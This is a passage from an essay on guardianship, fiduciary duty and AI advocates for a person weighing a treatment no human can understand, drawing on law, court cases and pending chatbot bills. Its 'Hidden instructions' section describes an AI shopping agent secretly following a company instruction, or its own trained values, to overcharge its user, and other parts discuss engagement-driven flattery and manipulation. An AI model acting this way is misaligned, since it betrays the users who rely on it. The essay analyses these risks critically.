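The 1921 act required a federal superintendent to supervise payments, and judges were responsible for appointing guardians. But the officials who were supposed to protect the wards often profited with the guardians or ignored what they did. A ward's complaint carried little weight because the law had already classed the ward as unfit to judge such matters.

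Today's guardians work under stricter laws, but officials still often fail to enforce them. Auditors in Miami-Dade County found that poor oversight at a non-profit guardianship program had led to questionable sales of dozens of vulnerable people's homes, according to WLRN's *Inspector General* (2024). Florida's regulator received 174 complaints about professional guardians in two years but rarely acted, according to a state audit described in Fox 4's *'Appalling findings'*. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025) concluded that the state did not adequately monitor wards' safety or ensure that courts appointed guardians only when appropriate, and that it had a backlog of complaints.

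Auditors' findings show that a right to complain is of little use to a ward if nobody investigates. Because auditors look for failures, the findings don't measure what share of guardians are dishonest.

### Helping the person decide

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006, moves away from guardianship. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which means they can hold rights and make choices that the law must respect. Governments must give them access to the support they may need to exercise that capacity.

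In supported decision-making, the person makes their own decisions with help from others. A sister might explain a tenancy agreement in short sentences, or a friend might go with the person to the doctor and ask questions the two of them had prepared. The helper cannot sign on the person's behalf merely because the person has chosen badly.

One well-known case concerned Jenny Hatch, a Virginia woman with Down syndrome. Her mother and stepfather sought guardianship, and for a time she had to live in group homes, although she wanted to live with two friends who had employed her at their thrift shop. In 2013 a judge made the friends her guardians for only one year, during which they were to help her move to supported decision-making. In 2015 Texas became the first US state to formally recognize supported decision-making agreements, and other states followed.

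The evidence that this works is encouraging but limited. Small pilot programs in several countries have reported that participants became more confident and took a larger part in decisions about their own lives. But these programs mostly enrolled volunteers who already had people willing to help them, and few had a comparison group. They provide little evidence about how this would work for someone who has no friends, or whose only helper wants their money. A helper can also steer a decision just by choosing what to explain.

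The sharpest disagreement concerns people who can't express a decision even with help. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention called on governments to abolish substitute decision-making. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee said, decisions should follow the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences rather than their best interests. Canada, Australia and some other countries had already declared that they understood the convention to allow substitute decision-making in some circumstances.

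For a man in a coma, the best interpretation of his will looks much like substituted judgment, because someone else chooses the treatment, whatever the law calls that person. Cases are harder when the patient expresses a clear wish. Someone with severe anorexia may refuse food and say plainly that she would rather die than gain weight. Many psychiatrists would override her and think it cruel not to. Some defenders of the convention reply that doctors have long been too quick to treat an unwelcome wish as a symptom.

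Support would help the woman of sixty with most of the treatment offer. A friend could talk through the twenty years with her and ask how earlier patients were living. An AI advocate could do this better and still leave the decision to her. But no helper, human or AI, could explain the unnamed effect.

### Does every human need a surrogate?

One could argue that a patient needs a surrogate to decide about a treatment no human can understand. Clinicians judge capacity separately for each decision, and capacity requires understanding, so every human would lack the capacity to decide about that treatment.

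The argument has an awkward result even if each step is right. A surrogate is useful because they can weigh options that the patient can't, as the pneumonia patient's wife can weigh hospital against home. But if every human lacks capacity for the treatment offer, so do the woman's husband, her doctor and the judge who would appoint her guardian. Only another AI could be a competent surrogate, and its power to decide for her would come from humans who were no better able to judge the treatment than she was.

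The argument also implies that something is wrong with her. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, people lack capacity only if they can't decide because of "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain." The woman has no impairment, so she would keep the right to decide under this law.

A defender of the argument could ask why the cause matters, since a patient who can't follow an explanation because of a head injury is no less able to follow it than one who can't because it is beyond human understanding. Some disability advocates already object to the impairment clause because it subjects disabled people to a test that others don't face. If Parliament removed the clause to treat people equally, the woman would lose her protection.

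A better reply is that a finding of incapacity identifies people who need someone else to make a decision that most adults could make themselves, and a test that every adult fails cannot single them out.

But this reply makes her rights depend on who else is around. According to *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, the philosopher Daniel Wikler argued that if most people enhanced their intelligence, the enhanced majority would be justified in restricting the liberties of the unenhanced for their own good, just as competent people now do with those they judge incompetent. If he is right, the same argument would seem to apply when the more intelligent party is a machine. The paper rejects Wikler's conclusion and defends a classical liberal argument intended to protect people of ordinary ability.

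The Quapaw land law is a good reason to side with the liberals here. It measured competence by comparison with another group, and officials from that group made the judgment. A fixed standard is safer. An adult who can understand ordinary risks, keep her own aims in mind and say what she wants should keep her legal standing, however intelligent others become. Her failure to understand the treatment should not give someone else power over her, though this doesn't show that she can validly accept it.

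Her ability to refuse matters most here. A patient who lacks capacity can't always block treatment by objecting, because the surrogate may agree to it anyway. If the argument justified giving the woman a surrogate in this ordinary sense, it would also justify taking away her veto, even though she fully understands what refusal involves.

Some bioethicists would make this harder for her. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed a sliding scale that requires a higher level of capacity for choices that threaten a patient's welfare, as refusing twenty healthy years does. But she can describe what she would give up and say why she doesn't want to risk a permanent change that nobody can explain to her. The only thing she can't judge is whether she would have welcomed the change. We don't appoint guardians to accept jobs abroad for people who turn them down, though those people often can't judge whether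 they would have welcomed the move.

So her lack of understanding could at most stop her from accepting the treatment by herself. If it did, a surrogate would have trouble applying each of the three standards. She has no recorded wishes about an effect that has no name. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate must work out what she would choose if she had capacity. For the pneumonia patient, this means imagining the man his family knew ten years ago, but the woman has never been able to understand the treatment. To imagine her with that ability, the surrogate would have to imagine a mind unlike any human's, which might not care about the things she cares about.

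Preference predictors would not solve this problem. A survey can't show what similar people would choose if none of them understands the option, and her emails won't mention it. Marchegiani expects a personalized model to produce a plausible but unfounded guess in this situation. Researchers couldn't check the guess by the usual method of comparing it with competent people's answers, because on this argument nobody is competent to answer.

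But she does have general values. She may care more about loving her children than about living to ninety, or have always preferred a familiar life to an exciting one. A surrogate who understood the effect could apply these values to it. That is a reasonable form of substituted judgment, and roughly what her adviser is meant to do under the exception in her written mandate. It would fail if the effect raised a question that nothing in her life had prepared her to answer. The surrogate would then have to decide by her best interests, which would mean relying on its own view of what makes a human life go well.

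Medicine already does this for babies, who have no values for a surrogate to follow. But the parents who decide for a baby understand the operation, and the child may grow up to understand it too and tell them they were wrong. The woman could never check her surrogate's decision this way.

The woman also differs from most patients with surrogates because she can answer for herself. She can say that she wants the treatment, that she doesn't, or that she wants someone else to judge the part she can't follow. Surrogates may act on predictions because their patients can't answer. An accurate prediction that she would say yes is not her permission, any more than the man with the mole had consented while he was still making up his mind.

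Even if she lacks the capacity to decide about the treatment, she can probably still choose who should decide. Many people with early dementia can't compare two operations but know that they want their daughter, not their son, to make the decision. Since capacity depends on the decision, she keeps this choice even if the argument that every human needs a surrogate is right. A court would have no good reason to impose a guardian while she could appoint an adviser for this one decision, keep her right to refuse, and dismiss the adviser at any time before the injection.

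## Fiduciary duty: what it demands and who would owe it

Until she dismisses her adviser, the woman of sixty depends on how it uses the power she has given it. A fiduciary is a person or company that has discretion over someone else's interests and must use it for that person, the beneficiary. Trustees, lawyers, company directors and investment advisers are standard examples. If the woman's adviser were a fiduciary, it would owe her loyal and careful advice even when she couldn't tell whether she was getting it.

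### Why a contract is not enough

A client who loses a lawsuit usually can't tell whether her case was weak or her lawyer had a reason to settle early, whereas a buyer who ordered a blue sofa can see that a red one is wrong. The client also couldn't have written a contract that covered every choice the lawyer might face. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that a general duty of loyalty is supposed to make such a contract unnecessary.

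Someone with power over another person owes them a fiduciary duty only if they have also undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in that person's interest, and that person reasonably relies on this. Employers have a great deal of power over their workers' lives but owe them no fiduciary duty, as Lange (2026) notes in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. An agent whom a buyer pays to choose a car for her has undertaken to act in her interest, but a car dealer has not, even if he knows far more than she does.

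### Four duties and how to breach them

Lange divides a fiduciary's duties into loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Other writers divide them differently, and US investment law names only care and loyalty, but the content is much the same. Suppose a trustee manages money that a ten-year-old boy has inherited.

Loyalty means acting in the boy's interests and not putting her own or anyone else's ahead of them. She breaches it if she puts his money into a business she partly owns. Care means using competent and informed judgement. If she never opens the accounts, she breaches this duty even if his investments do well, because care requires her to find out what she can.

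Good faith limits the purposes for which she may use her power. She breaches it if she chooses every company to advance her political beliefs, even if the investments make the boy richer and she gains no money, because nobody gave her the power for that purpose. Candour requires her to tell the boy's family what they need to know to protect him, at the start and whenever it changes. She breaches it if she moves everything into a much riskier fund without telling them.

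The duty of candour overlaps with the disclosure that consent requires, but it lasts longer. A surgeon discloses most of the risks before an operation, while a trustee must keep reporting for as long as she holds the money.

### Breach without harm

The trustee's investment in her own business is a breach even if it triples the boy's money. For Lange, the wrong lies in the basis on which she decided. English judges took this view as early as 1726, in *Keech v Sandford*. A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The court made him hand it over, with the profits, even though the child could never have had it. The judge reasoned that if trustees could keep such leases, few would try very hard to renew them for the children.

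The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1963 about an advisory firm that bought shares shortly before recommending them to its clients, then sold when the price rose. It held that the regulator didn't have to show that the firm meant harm or that any client had lost money.

A rule that punished only proven harm would deter very little when clients can't judge the advice. Suppose an adviser earns an extra $10,000 by steering a patient towards the wrong treatment, and patients discover this in one case out of 20. If the only penalty is to repay the $10,000, the adviser repays $500 on average. The penalty would have to exceed $200,000 to deter a purely selfish adviser. If no human can judge the advice, hardly anyone will discover the fault, and no realistic penalty will be large enough. But anyone with access to the accounts can still find out whether the adviser took a payment.

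The rule also protects clients from advisers who mean well. A doctor who owns part of a scanning clinic may sincerely believe that all her patients need scans.

In 1993 the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that fiduciary duties are ordinary contract terms that the law fills in by default, the terms the parties would have chosen if they had bargained over the matter. On this contractarian view, a harmless conflict is not a wrong in itself, and a ban on conflicts is worth having only when clients would want to pay for it. The boy's family might prefer a trustee who partly owns the business, if she knows it well and charges less.

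Contractarians can easily explain why clients may relax some duties. They would probably also give the woman an adviser with no stake in the treatment, since someone who can't judge the advice would bargain for that. They disagree with their critics when an adviser offers her a discount for waiving its duty of loyalty. Contractarians have less reason to object if she knows what she is giving up. But she would have to weigh the discount against the risk of disloyal advice about an effect she can't describe, and it is hard to see how she could price that risk.

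### When consent cannot cure a conflict

A fiduciary may normally act under a conflict of interest if the beneficiary gives informed consent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) quotes a standard summary of the conditions. The agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every material fact that she knows or should know, unless the client already knows it or doesn't want to know it. The consent must cover a particular transaction or a specified type of transaction that the client could expect in the normal course of business. Blanket consent to any conflict would probably not qualify. A client who consents to a conflict is still entitled to advice in her best interest.

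Suppose the woman's adviser tells her that its developer will receive $5,000 if she accepts the treatment. She understands this statement, but the SEC also expects a client to understand the size of a conflict and its potential effect on the advice. A home buyer can do this. She can see that her agent's commission might tempt him to let her overpay by a few thousand dollars, and she can check the price with a second valuation. The woman doesn't know what the advice would have been without the payment, so she can't tell whether the $5,000 changed one phrase or the whole recommendation.

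The patient appointed an adviser because she couldn't understand the treatment well enough to give informed consent to it. The adviser now needs her informed consent to its conflict of interest, and the same lack of understanding gets in the way. This difficulty rarely arises in ordinary fiduciary law.

The SEC requires advisers to put each client in a position to understand what she is agreeing to, but not to confirm that she has understood. However, they may not accept her consent if they knew, or should have known, that she didn't understand. The Commission applied this rule as early as 1948 to an adviser named Arleen Hughes, whose agreements with her clients didn't protect her because some of the clients hadn't understood them. A human adviser can often argue that the client appeared to understand. A system that was very good at reading people would usually detect whether she had, so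 her signature would seldom be a defense.

Under the SEC's final guidance, an adviser who can't explain a conflict well enough for informed consent should eliminate it, or reduce it until informed consent is possible. Some in the industry had doubted that a conflict could ever be too difficult to disclose, and Allianz told the SEC that it had never encountered such a conflict.

Lange sets out a stricter sequence, in which the fiduciary must eliminate the conflict if possible, otherwise neutralise it by keeping it from influencing the decision, and stop the activity if that fails too. The developer can easily eliminate the conflict over the $5,000 by refusing the money and charging the woman the same fee whatever she decides. Elimination would be harder if one company had built both the adviser and the system offering the treatment, since the company would still have an interest in its treatment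 succeeding. The company might neutralise the conflict by handing control of the adviser to an independent body. Outsiders could then test the adviser on old proposals with known results. If they found that the adviser still favoured the company, it would have to stop advising on the company's offers.

If the conflicted adviser stopped and every other capable adviser came from the same company, the woman would have no adviser and might turn down twenty good years. Under trust law, a trustee who wants to buy the boy's house can ask a court to approve the sale, since the boy is too young to consent, and the judge can have the house valued. But no judge could value the unnamed effect. The woman could still listen to the conflicted adviser as she would listen to a salesman, provided nobody told her it was on her side.

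### The system, its developer or a separate advocate

| Who would owe the duty | In its favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system that proposes the treatment | It knows the most about the treatment | It is the other party to the agreement, and she can't sue software |
| The developer of an assistant she relies on | It controls the assistant and can pay damages | It may profit from what she decides |
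| A separate advocate | It can have no stake in the offer | It may not understand the treatment, and someone still has to run it |

A system could make a person an offer and still be their fiduciary, just as surgeons propose operations and are still their patients' fiduciaries. But a surgeon has agreed to act for the patient, and other surgeons can review the work.

The system's legal position is a more basic obstacle. Riedl and Desai note that a human agent agrees to take on the role and can face financial or even criminal penalties for abusing it. Software does neither, so for now a "loyal" system is only one that somebody has built to behave loyally. A digital mind with legal rights might be able to accept the duty itself, but it would also have its own interests, and the woman would have to rely on it to put hers first whenever it advised her.

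### Lange's case against the developer

Lange argues that the companies behind long-used AI assistants are already fiduciaries in the moral sense and should act accordingly. He reasons that such a company has continuing control over things that matter greatly to users, including their time, mental health and ability to make decisions. Users can't protect themselves, because they can't see how the company trains and changes the assistant. They also come to rely on the assistant as they confide in it and build habits around it. These facts create a fiduciary relationship when combined with an undertaking, which the company makes through the assistant's design. An assistant that sounds attentive and concerned invites people to trust it, and Lange holds that small print denying the undertaking doesn't cancel it.

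Someone who has used an assistant for months, adjusted it to her tastes and told it about her divorce is probably in this relationship, while someone who used it once to convert a recipe is not. Once a service crosses the threshold, the company owes all four duties, which become more demanding as the service becomes more intimate. If one company trains the model and another runs the service, each is responsible for what it controls. Lange leaves out models that people run on their own computers.

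By this test, the developer of an adviser that had managed the woman's health for years would be a fiduciary. The developer of an unfamiliar system that made her a single offer probably wouldn't be, however much power the system had over her that day.

Lange wants companies to change how they are organised as well as how their assistants talk. To meet the duty of loyalty, they should separate the staff who answer for engagement figures from the staff who decide how the assistant treats people, and let outsiders review the assistant's training. The duty of care requires them to look across many users for harms that build up too slowly for any one user to notice, such as a growing delusion. This means watching people more closely, which Lange admits gives the company still more power over them.

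Candour requires a company to warn users before a major change. After one companion app altered its chatbot without telling users, the share of posts about mental health in their online community rose roughly fivefold. Good faith can rule out even well-meant changes. In Lange's example, a company decides users would be better off if its assistant disagreed with them more often. It announces the change, gives its reasons and expects to lose business. Lange still considers this a breach, because users didn't sign up for the company's view of what is good for them. Similarly, a company would wrong the woman if it made her adviser warier of permanent treatments during her 30 days of waiting merely because it thought her too adventurous. It could still repair a dangerous fault if safety was its real reason.

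Lange's most demanding claim is about training. A firm can remove a financial adviser's commission and keep the advice. But if a company trains an assistant to keep people subscribed, the conflict of interest is built into the assistant's judgement. His measures for loyalty work only if engineers can separate that conflict from the judgement. If they can't, he says, the company has to stop.

This is a good account of who should be held responsible for flattery and manipulation, where reviewers can read the conversations and see what went wrong. It would help the woman less, because reviewers could confirm that nobody at the company stood to gain from her acceptance but couldn't tell whether the advice about the unnamed effect was good.

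### Hidden instructions

A company can also make an assistant act against its user's interests with a line in the system prompt, text that the company adds to the conversation and users normally don't see. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who asks an AI agent to buy something for less than $500. One seller charges $425 and another $450, and the agent follows an instruction to choose the more expensive one because its company has a deal with that seller. The shopper is satisfied and never learns that the other seller charged $25 less. OpenAI's published rules for its models in February 2025 ranked the instructions of platforms and developers above those of users.

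A human buyer who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. In another version, the agent chooses the more expensive seller because that seller campaigns against animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the agent acquired in training. The company makes nothing from this, but the shopper still pays for somebody else's cause, much as the boy's trustee used his money for her politics.

Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train agents to be loyal to the user, within the law, as well as helpful, honest and harmless. They hope companies will adopt this as good practice before regulators force them to. Publishing agents' hidden instructions would also help, since anyone could then object to one like "recommend our partner clinics," but it would not reveal a bias that came from training.

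### Digital fiduciaries and their critics

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would extend fiduciary duty to conversational agents in general, because companies design them to seem like trusted advisers. The companies would owe the duty, which answers the objection that a tool can't be loyal. An agent would disclose a conflict of interest at the top of its message. If a payday lender had funded the platform, for example, the agent would say so before discussing business loans. It would decline to answer if the conflict threatened the user badly enough. It would still respect the user's choices, so if she asked about vaping, it could explain the risks and then give her the information.

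Erickson argues, against those who think this unworkable, that law firms and medical practices have managed it. But when a patient sues a doctor for carelessness, other doctors can tell the court what a competent one would have done, and nobody can do the same for advice that no expert can follow. Disloyalty is easier to prove than carelessness because there are records of payments.

These proposals draw on an older one by the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argued in the 2010s that companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter should be "information fiduciaries." As *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019) summarises his view, ordinary people depend on these companies and are very vulnerable to them, so the companies should legally owe users the kind of duties that doctors and lawyers owe. In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill along these lines.

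Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, feared that the proposal would make people complacent about the power of these companies. Their shorter account, *Symposium*, lists several tensions in it. Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders as long as the company's revenue comes from advertising. Unlike a doctor, Facebook doesn't exercise professional judgement on anyone's behalf. A beneficiary also normally understands and approves the main terms of the relationship, but surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests.

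The point about judgement doesn't apply to an AI adviser, because the woman wants it to use judgement on her behalf. The shareholder problem still applies, though LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* replies that the company and its directors are separate fiduciaries, and that corporate law routinely deals with such conflicts. This seems right as law, since directors already have to obey safety rules that cost their shareholders money. But it doesn't show that a company would serve users well if nearly all its income depended on not doing so.

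The failure of consent can support arguments for or against calling the relationship fiduciary. Khan and Pozen take it as a sign that the relationship isn't really fiduciary. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) argues that companies "manufacture consent to boilerplate terms that no one reads," and proposes a duty of loyalty as a remedy. The second view fits the woman better, because she would have less need of a fiduciary if she could understand and approve everything that mattered. But then she must not be able to sign the duty away by clicking a button.

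A separate advocate avoids most of these conflicts, because it can work only for the person deciding and charge the same whatever she decides. A person or company would still have to run the advocate and answer for it in court, so the legal duty would fall on them. The proposing system's developer would keep the more limited duties of anyone who seeks consent, such as telling her what it knows. This division seems better than having one party both make the proposal and protect her from it, as long as the advocate understands enough of the proposal to be useful.

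### The law in 2026

According to Erickson, fiduciary duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. But people who are already fiduciaries keep their duties when they use it. A US investment adviser that gives advice through a chatbot still owes its clients care and loyalty.

Companies can also be liable for what their chatbots tell people, without being fiduciaries. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a bereaved traveller about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was about carelessness, though, and an assistant can give accurate information while serving someone else's interests.

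North Carolina legislators have tried to create a duty of loyalty for chatbots. Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) reported that a 2025 bill, S624, was still in committee in March 2026. A similar bill, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), went to the Senate's rules committee on 4 May. A draft amendment to another bill, the General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), also includes such a duty.

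The May bill would forbid companies to design chatbots that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests, or to influence users towards results against those interests. It would apply to companies with yearly revenue above $100,000 or more than 5,000 monthly users in the United States. But it defines best interests as those affected when a user entrusts the company with "data, labor, or attention." A permanent change to someone's mind might not fall under any of these.

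Chatbots that deal substantially with health information would also need a licence. To get and keep one, a company would have to show in controlled trials that its chatbot works, compare it with human experts and get experts in the field to endorse it. These demands are sensible for a chatbot that advises on blood pressure, but no human expert could honestly endorse an adviser's judgement of the unnamed effect.

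One clause would require companies to tell users that a chatbot is not sentient and has no "personal preferences or feelings." If digital minds ever existed and the system offering the treatment had preferences, this notice would be false and would hide the conflict the woman most needed to know about.

Most other chatbot laws deal with particular harms. California's SB 243 makes companies tell minors that they are talking to an AI and remind them to take breaks, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The governor vetoed a stricter bill on companion chatbots for minors. Colorado has passed the *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would stop companies from disclaiming liability for harmful or misleading answers.

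Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists many bills that aim to keep minors away from manipulative features or extreme harms, several of which failed in 2026. Gluck and Fryc sort the year's bills by what they regulate, including advertising, data sharing and attempts to maximise engagement. Rules like these can remove some common conflicts of interest without using the word "fiduciary." They are easier to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, but they can't cover conflicts that legislators didn't anticipate.

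### The benevolent master

Even if the woman had an adviser that kept all four duties, some political philosophers would object to its power over her. The political scientist Robert Dahl opposed "guardianship," or rule by those who know best. According to Rost, Dahl argued that no group of people could have the knowledge and virtue that such rule demands. A superintelligent system might have the knowledge. The Osage guardians knew enough about money, and what they did with it shows why virtue matters too.

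The philosopher Philip Pettit would object even to a virtuous guardian. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, and one person dominates another by having an uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not they use it. A slave whose master is kind and always leaves him alone is still not free, because the master could change his mind. By the same reasoning, an adviser that could override the woman at will would dominate her, even if it never did so. On Pettit's view, she needs effective control over the adviser, which a promise of good behaviour doesn't give her.

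The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent answers that a state's authority over its people comes from its fiduciary obligations to them and doesn't depend on their consent or on its superior knowledge. Unlike a master, a fiduciary may use power only for the beneficiary. The boy never chose his trustee and couldn't follow what she does, but she isn't his master, because she holds the money on terms that she can't change to suit herself.

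This is a good reply in the boy's case, because a court can read the trustee's accounts and replace her. Rost finds that fiduciary theory is the account of authority most favorable to a superintelligent system with a limited role, but also the one that the gap in ability undermines most. Fiduciary rule requires that people be able to assess their ruler's performance and take the power back, even if they didn't choose the ruler.

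Rost adds that the usual safeguards would fail together. One safeguard can make up for the lack of another. Although a central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, its governors still answer to lawmakers, who can replace them. But if the overseers can't judge the work at all, they learn little from openness or questioning, and they don't know when to impose a penalty. The four duties have the same weakness. A court that can't follow the advice will struggle to find a breach of care and won't recognise a material fact that the adviser left out.

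Power could also grow by steps that each look sensible. Rost describes legislatures that see a system do well in one area and vote to give it another. The woman might expand her mandate in the same way, adding her money one year and her family's affairs the next.

Still, she is better off than the citizens Rost has in mind, who live under a single system with authority over their society. He grants that several systems checking one another might do better. Some of her safeguards don't depend on understanding the advice. An auditor can trace payments to the adviser, and she can see whether it stops when she tells it to. She can also keep the final decision, so even an adviser that met every duty would have earned only her attention. If she disliked its advice or grew uneasy about it, she could dismiss the adviser without proving anything, but she would need another to turn to.

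## Personal AI advocates: proposals, human precedents and objections

An advocate speaks for someone without deciding for them. A surrogate for the woman of sixty would accept or decline the treatment on her behalf, whereas an advocate would explain the offer to her, question the system that made it, negotiate its terms and leave the decision to her. A personal AI advocate is an AI system that does this for one person. The adviser in her written mandate has more power, because it could accept treatments in her name.

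An advocate may also be able to get an offer changed into one that the client understands, while a tutor or an interpreter can only work with the offer as it stands.

### Advocates for people who lack capacity

The law in England and Wales has provided for human advocates of this sort since 2007. Independent mental capacity advocates mostly help people who lack the capacity to decide about serious medical treatment or a long-term move, and who have no family or friends for officials to consult. According to the UK government's guidance on the service, *Making decisions*, an advocate may meet the client in private, copy relevant records and ask for a second medical opinion. The doctor or council official making the decision must take the advocate's report into account. If the decision-maker seems to have ignored it, the advocate can complain or try to bring the case before the Court of Protection,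 which handles disputes about people without capacity. An advocate may not have links to the client's care or to the body that called them in.

Advocates don't make the decision, and they aren't supposed to say which option they prefer. Many of their clients can't express a view. In that case, the advocate can ask officials how the proposal would improve or worsen each of eight areas of the person's life. According to the guidance, "asking 'why?' can be very powerful."

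An AI advocate could ask the system offering the treatment the same questions, such as what the unnamed effect would do to the woman's friendships or to the way she spends her evenings, without first understanding the effect. But asking a doctor "why?" works partly because other people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

*The Sixth Year of the Independent Mental Capacity Advocacy (IMCA) Service* (Bonnerjea, 2014) describes how an advocate helped Kemar, a 35-year-old man with learning difficulties who had lived independently until he had a stroke. His social worker had found him a place in a residential home and planned to move him the next day. The advocate asked to see the home first and found that Kemar would have to spend most of the day in a wheelchair or a small bedroom. After the advocate pressed for other options, Kemar went to a rehabilitation unit, where he recovered well enough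 to expect to live independently again.

Advocates in England took on 12,381 cases in the year to March 2013, more than twice as many as in the service's first year. Of these, 1,907 concerned serious medical treatment. One advocate's questions led a doctor to cancel a do-not-resuscitate order that a colleague had made without following the Act. Another helped a 105-year-old woman stay in the home where she was settled. But these are the advocates' own accounts of their successes, and Bonnerjea doesn't compare their clients with similar people who had no advocate.

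The advocates also reported obstacles, mostly other people's failure to tell them things. They received paperwork late, or learned of a move after it had happened. One consultant could not be reached because "he did not do emails." The advocates' right to see records is also limited, because under *Appointment of independent mental capacity advocates* (2008), the section of the Act that established the service, the person holding the records judges which of them may be relevant.

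This gap would be much more serious for the treatment offer, because the system holds nearly all the information about the effect. An advocate that could see only what the system selected as relevant would have the same problem as the woman reading a summary.

Some human advocates also said that councils wanted cheaper contracts and less time with each client. An AI advocate could spend as long with a client as she liked. It could also stay calm when relatives may not. *Is there a broader role for Independent Mental Capacity Advocates*, a study of critical care, raises the possibility that families in shock are not the best people to speak for a patient.

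### Advocates for living donors

Living organ donors are a closer parallel to the woman than the clients of mental capacity advocates are, because donors make the final decision themselves. A donor who offers her brother a kidney is a competent adult, but she is having an operation that her body doesn't need, at a hospital that is also trying to save her brother. In 2000 a meeting of transplant professionals recommended that every US centre operating on living donors have an independent advocate concerned only with the donor's interests, and US transplant programs now have to name one.

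According to UC Davis Health's *The Independent Living Donor Advocate*, the advocate works independently of the recipient's team and helps the donor understand the consent process, the medical evaluation and the surgery. The advocate also explains why the donor should return for check-ups six months, one year and two years after surgery.

Transplant professionals disagree about how independent a living donor's advocate should be. Some want advocates to be full members of the donor's care team so that they can collaborate throughout the process. Others think this would compromise the advocates' independence. The American Society of Transplantation's guidance, *The independent living donor advocate*, advises that advocates report to someone outside the transplant centre. It also recommends a narrow "veto power" tied to the elements of informed consent. The advocate could presumably stop an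 operation because the donor had misunderstood the risks, but not because donating seemed unwise.

A veto like this would be awkward for the treatment offer. An advocate required to block any treatment its client didn't fully understand would have to block this one, even if she wanted it and the effect was harmless. Dougherty's account of consent suggests that the advocate would need only to confirm that she knew roughly how large the effect was and how likely she was to welcome it, in which case it could let her go ahead.

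There is even less evidence about the effect of donor advocates than about mental capacity advocates. *A national survey of independent living donor advocates* (2012), which contacted every US centre operating on living donors, found that centres practise the role in different ways because the rules define it so loosely. Vittone and Crowell (2021) surveyed advocates again because earlier work had found that they differed in how they responded to ethical problems. The transplant society's working group proposed research into what difference advocates make.

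People who receive a face or hand transplant may need an advocate too. *Patient Advocacy in Vascularized Composite Allotransplantation* recommends that the advocate be independent of both the patient and the medical team. An advocate should know the patient's values, but shouldn't be so close that they hesitate to challenge the patient's thinking. An AI advocate trained to keep its users happy could easily know a patient's values but fail to challenge their thinking.

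### Three ways in which intermediaries differ

Most proposals for AI advocates come from people worried about who will control AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, classify intermediaries by whether they represent one party, like a lawyer, or go between parties, like a matchmaker; whose interests they advance; and how far they determine what the parties can do with each other. A telephone line determines almost none of this last part, while a shopping site determines which sellers a buyer sees and on what terms they trade.

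The three questions can also be put to the intermediaries the woman might use.

| Intermediary | Represents one party? | Whose interests it advances | How much it shapes the dealings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living donor advocate | Yes, the donor | The donor's | A little, since the donor also talks to the surgeons |
| Online shopping platform | No | Mostly its own | A great deal |
| Tutor supplied by the system offering the treatment | No | Possibly the system's | A great deal |
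| The woman's own advocate | Yes | Hers, if it is loyal | A great deal, since most of what she learns about the offer comes through it |

Kapoor and colleagues fear that the most popular agents will be "platform agents," controlled by companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta or by younger firms that want to replace them. Such an agent would have as much information about its user as a close friend does and could use it to sell her things. At present a traveller who likes a holiday flat can arrange a second stay directly with the owner, but if an agent makes all her bookings, she has fewer chances to bypass the company that runs the agent.

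The alternative is an "agent advocate," which acts only for its user. It might run on her computer or on a private server, and read websites for her so that they can't track her. If two people deal with each other through loyal representatives, neither depends on a company in the middle. Kapoor and colleagues would support such agents with publicly available models, common technical standards and competition law. They admit that nobody has found a way to make an agent reliably loyal, and that a company might start by selling advocates and later abandon that approach.

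If the woman's advocate were loyal, the answers to the first two questions would be favorable, but the answer to the third wouldn't change. A donor can compare her advocate's account with the surgeon's, but the woman can't follow the system's own account. Even a perfectly loyal advocate would therefore have enormous influence over what she thinks she is choosing.

Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal ability. This would be a sensible precaution for someone buying a car, but it would rule out the treatment offer unless her advocate were superintelligent too.

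### What else AI advocates might do

An advocate needs to know whether to press for what its client asks for or for what would serve her best. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes this choice using two terms from political theory. A delegate follows people's stated wishes, and a trustee uses its own judgement about their long-term interests. If the woman said, "Get me as many years as you can," a delegate would bargain for the most years. A trustee might notice that she had turned down every big change she had ever been offered, and bargain to remove the lasting effect instead. An advocate can partly avoid the choice by telling her what it has noticed and asking which she wants.

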